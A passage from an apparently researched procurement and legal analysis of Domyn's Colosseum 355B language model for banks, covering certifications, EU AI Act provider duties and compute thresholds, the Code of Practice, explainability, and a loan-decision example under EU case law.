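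Running the model in-house protects a bank well against a sudden cut-off, but over several years the bank would still need American suppliers to update and replace the system. NVIDIA's product agreement requires a paid subscription or a perpetual licence for its enterprise software, so a bank with a subscription could lose the right to run a container that still works. It could reduce that risk by buying the perpetual licence or by running the parameters with vLLM, an open-source program that the model card also lists. It would still need security updates and, eventually, new processors, and the card lists only NVIDIA's.

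### Certifications and customers

Domyn's *Compliance* (2024) page lists four ISO certifications and a SOC 2 report. Of these, ISO 27001 and the SOC 2 report concern security. An ISO 27001 certificate means that an auditor has checked an organisation's procedures against an international standard for managing information security. For a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor examines a service company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The other three certifications cover quality management, environmental management and greenhouse-gas accounting.

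Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 certifies a language model. The page listing Domyn's certifications is dated June 2024, seven months before Colosseum 355B launched, and the only product its policy names is Crystal. It says that Domyn renews its certifications every year, but labels the SOC 2 entry "2023". It does not show the certificates or say which offices, systems and services they cover, and no certification specific to Colosseum 355B was found. A bank should ask Domyn for the current SOC 2 report and the scope of the ISO 27001 certificate. Both would help it judge Domyn as a supplier, especially if Domyn's staff will have access to the bank's systems. They would be of little use in judging the security of an in-house installation, which depends mostly on the bank's own controls.

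We found no customers running Colosseum 355B. At the launch, Pollina and Za reported only that iGenius was in contact with potential users. According to TelecomTalk's *iGenius and Nvidia to Build AI Supercomputer for Highly Regulated Sectors*, the company said in December 2024 that the first to adopt its models included asset and wealth managers, among them "F100 global financial institutions". It named none of them, and they were presumably using earlier models, since Colosseum 355B was not yet out. ALTÉRRA, the climate fund that signed up in 2026, is a named customer, but for Domyn's AI platform. Some banks may well run the model without saying so, since banks seldom publicise their internal systems. A prospective buyer could reasonably ask Domyn to put it in touch with a customer running the model.

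## Legal compliance and explainability: what was claimed and what was checked

A bank that keeps its client records on its own machines still has to use the model lawfully. Suppliers often call their models "compliant", which can mean at least three things:

- The supplier meets the duties that the EU's AI Act places on companies offering general-purpose AI models.
- The customer's own use of the model is lawful.
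- An outside body has examined the supplier or the customer and certified what it found.

None of these guarantees the others. For example, a bank can use a model illegally even if the supplier's paperwork is perfect, and it can lawfully use a poorly documented model for a task such as translating its press releases.

Domyn's claims are mostly about the company itself or products other than Colosseum 355B. In June 2025 it promised a European AI ecosystem "meeting the highest standards for compliance, control, and trust" (Domyn, 2025). In April 2026 it described a set of agents it was still developing as "aligned with the European AI Act". iGenius was more modest on the model card for Colosseum 355B and encouraged developers to work with their own teams to make sure the model meets their industry's requirements.

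### What the AI Act asks of a provider

The AI Act's "provider" is the company that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, a provider must do the following:

- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing and energy use for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models
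- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training text.

The Act waives the first two duties for some open-source models, but Colosseum 355B doesn't qualify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude models whose licences limit them to research or require a separate licence for commercial use, and iGenius's model card states both restrictions.

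Providers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is among the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. They must test how the model behaves under attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet that threshold.

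The Commission accepts the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token. If the base model was Nemotron-4 340B, as the published figures suggest, the sums are:

- Base model: 6 × 341 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵
- Domyn's continued pretraining: 6 × 355 billion × 2 to 2.5 trillion ≈ 4.3 to 5.3 × 10²⁴
- Total: about 2.3 to 2.4 × 10²⁵

The total is more than twice the threshold. Training in FP8 doesn't lower it, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. The total would probably exceed the threshold even with a different base model. At 8 trillion tokens, any model with more than about 208 billion parameters passes 10²⁵ operations, and Domyn's base model needed only a few extra layers to reach 355 billion.

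A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission treats that standard as rising over time, so Domyn would have a good case by now for Colosseum 355B, helped by the model's modest benchmark scores. But this argument would nearly contradict Domyn's launch release, which called the model state of the art.

### Does Domyn count as the provider?

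Domyn sells the model under its own name, but another company probably did most of the training. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

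| Token counts used | Base model's training | Domyn's training | Domyn's as a share of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGenius's model card: 9 trillion, then 2 trillion | 1.84 × 10²⁵ | 0.43 × 10²⁵ | 23% |
| 9 trillion, then NVIDIA's figure of 2.5 trillion | 1.84 × 10²⁵ | 0.53 × 10²⁵ | 29% |
| NVIDIA's post: 8 trillion, then 2.5 trillion | 1.64 × 10²⁵ | 0.53 × 10²⁵ | 32.5% |

Domyn is below a third in every row, but only slightly below in the last. The first two rows are probably more accurate because they include the last trillion tokens of Nemotron-4 340B's training. Fine-tuning makes little difference, since Domyn's million examples would add only about 0.05% to its total if they averaged 1,000 tokens each.

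The length of the run gives a rough check, because the Commission also lets companies estimate compute from the number of processors, their top speed, running time and utilisation. By that method, 2,880 H100s at 37% utilisation would need about 67 days to reach a third of the base model's 1.84 × 10²⁵ operations. NVIDIA wrote that Domyn finished within two months.

This arithmetic can't settle the legal question, though. The Commission tolerates errors of up to 30% in such estimates, enough to push the higher figures past one third. The one-third test is also only indicative, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. Someone could argue that quadrupling the context changed the model significantly, or that the nearly unchanged test scores show it did not.

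A fallback rule also covers companies that cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took. If the original model poses systemic risk, their limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Domyn's training exceeds that on any of these figures, but the rule probably doesn't apply, because NVIDIA published everything needed to estimate the computing used for Nemotron-4 340B.

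If Domyn is the provider, it owes documentation to a bank that wants to build its own system on the model, although a company that modified an existing model has to document only its own changes. If Domyn is not the provider, it may have no duty under these rules to tell the bank anything about the 2 trillion or more tokens it added. The bank's contract should therefore require Domyn to supply the documents the bank needs.

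Either way, the deadline has not arrived. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the guidelines give providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before the duties took effect, including Colosseum 355B. Providers do not have to retrain these models. They may also leave gaps in their account of the training data if the information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they must disclose and justify those gaps.

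The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Domyn's recurring revenue is in the tens of millions, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, a serious sum for a company of its size.

### The Code of Practice and the Hiroshima process

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models on 10 July 2025. Six days later Domyn (2025) announced that it intended to sign. It said that its approach already included the Code's principles, and that it had taken part in the drafting and supported simpler rules for small companies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Domyn as a signatory, along with OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI, but does not list NVIDIA, which probably made the base model.

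Signing is voluntary and requires little more than a form signed by a senior executive. The company commits to the Code's measures, and the Commission then focuses on checking whether it follows them. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting each model, and another chapter covers copyright. A third, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission's list doesn't show whether Domyn accepted that chapter. Domyn's announcement welcomed some of the chapter's concessions to small companies, such as letting one person oversee systemic risks instead of a committee, so the company had at least considered how the chapter might affect it.

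Domyn's signature on the Code has some value for a bank because it gives the European Commission specific written commitments against which to judge the company, but it is not evidence of an audit. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code describes no inspection before signing, and a company may withdraw at any time. The Commission also said that it would treat signatories who had not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith. Even full adherence does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act; only harmonised technical standards can do that, once they exist.

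Most of the documentation goes to the AI Office or to companies building on the model, so a bank would have to ask for it. The training summary has to be public, and the one Domyn published in 2026 is for Domyn Large. Domyn says it has since released the parameters, datasets and training code of the small Domyn Edge under open licences, so outsiders can examine what went into that model. The model card for Colosseum 355B describes the training text in only a few sentences.

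Domyn's July 2025 announcement also mentioned the company's part in the Hiroshima process, through which the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a scheme in which companies report how they follow that code. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists iGenius among the 17 organisations in the task force that helped develop the scheme.

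Domyn doesn't seem to have used the scheme. The OECD list of submitted reports, which ran to 19 November 2026, contains none from Domyn or iGenius. Other task force members, including Anthropic, Microsoft and NEC, had each filed twice. When the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version in May, designed partly for smaller companies, more than 50 organisations had promised a report, but Domyn was not among them. Domyn did not have to file, and the OECD does not check what companies submit. But buyers would have learned more about how Domyn manages risk from a report than from its membership of the task force.

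### What "explainable" can mean

In the same announcement, Domyn wrote that technical excellence must go with "robust oversight, explainability, and societal impact". It did not define explainability, a term that could cover several different things a bank might need.

A researcher might want to know which calculations among the model's 355 billion parameters led to an answer. Neither the model card nor NVIDIA's post explains this. A bank with its own copy could let researchers study the parameters, which a hosted model normally doesn't allow. But this would be a research project, and the results would be of little use to a loan officer.

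An auditor is more likely to want a trail of sources and queries. If Crystal reports that loan defaults rose in one region, the auditor can check the answer by reading and rerunning the database query. NVIDIA describes query execution as part of Crystal, and in June 2025 Domyn listed tools for auditability and governance as features of its platform. A bank that licenses only Colosseum 355B would have to build the trail itself. Even a complete trail shows only what information the model received and what it did with its tools, not why it drew a particular conclusion.

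A client who has been refused a loan wants to know why. The bank could ask the model, but the model writes an explanation in the same way as any other text, by predicting likely tokens, so its stated reasons may not match the calculation behind the original answer. It might cite the client's low income when the client's postcode was the deciding factor. Domyn Large writes out its reasoning before it answers, which gives a reviewer more to read but doesn't remove this problem.

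By November 2026 Domyn also offered governance products that evaluate and score a model's answers before users see them. It introduced these products well after Colosseum 355B. Such a check might stop a bad answer, but it does not explain the answers that pass.

### A loan application

In June 2025, Domyn named Intesa Sanpaolo, one of Italy's largest banks, as a client. That doesn't show that the bank uses Colosseum 355B, but lending is an obvious use for a model aimed at banks. A bank might, for example, give the model an application for a €15,000 personal loan and ask whether to approve it.

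The AI Act classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the resulting duties as risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and a conformity assessment (a formal check that the system meets the rules). A bank that builds such a system on a general-purpose model becomes the system's provider and takes on these duties. Domyn's signature on the Code of Practice does not fulfil any of them. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, so the date may have changed.

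Data protection law already gives the applicant a right to an explanation of a fully automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this requires on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

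By that standard, the bank could not answer the applicant by handing over the model's parameters or describing how language models work. The trail of sources would help establish which of her data the model received. To find out how the data affected the recommendation, the bank could rerun the application with a monthly income of €2,200 instead of €1,900 and see whether it changed.

A bank that runs the model in-house can keep the same version and repeat the test months later. But a language model's output can change with details that should not matter, such as the order of the fields on a form. The bank would have to repeat the test with many small variations before it could tell the applicant that her income made the difference. The model card reports no tests of this kind and none for bias in lending.

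Having an officer sign every decision would avoid the problem only if the officer really makes the decision. In the SCHUFA case of 2023 (C-634/21), the same court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. So an officer who nearly always follows the model's recommendation would give the bank little protection.

A better design would keep the model out of the decision. The bank could use a conventional scoring formula that gives fixed points for income, existing debts and missed payments, and have Colosseum 355B find the documents and draft the letter. The reasons would then come from the formula instead of the language model, and an officer could check the letter against them. The high-risk rules might still apply to the scoring system.

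### Outside checks

NVIDIA says in its post that Colosseum 355B gives businesses "confidence in the accuracy of the model output", but iGenius warns on the model card that the model may give inaccurate answers or leave out key information. The warning is the better guide for a bank, since NVIDIA cites no independent check of accuracy. Domyn mentions no outside audit of the model in its July 2025 announcement, its April 2026 post or the model card, and the security certifications on its website cover the company's own procedures.

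The AI Act has no procedure for approving a general-purpose model before it goes on sale, so Sharka's launch-day presentation to the European Commission, which Pollina and Za reported, was not an approval. The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, have it withdrawn from the market. The Act lets the provider of a credit system do its own conformity assessment, so a bank that builds one would not need an outside certifier. If the bank wanted an independent opinion, it would have to hire an auditor, who would need access to the model and to Domyn's training records.
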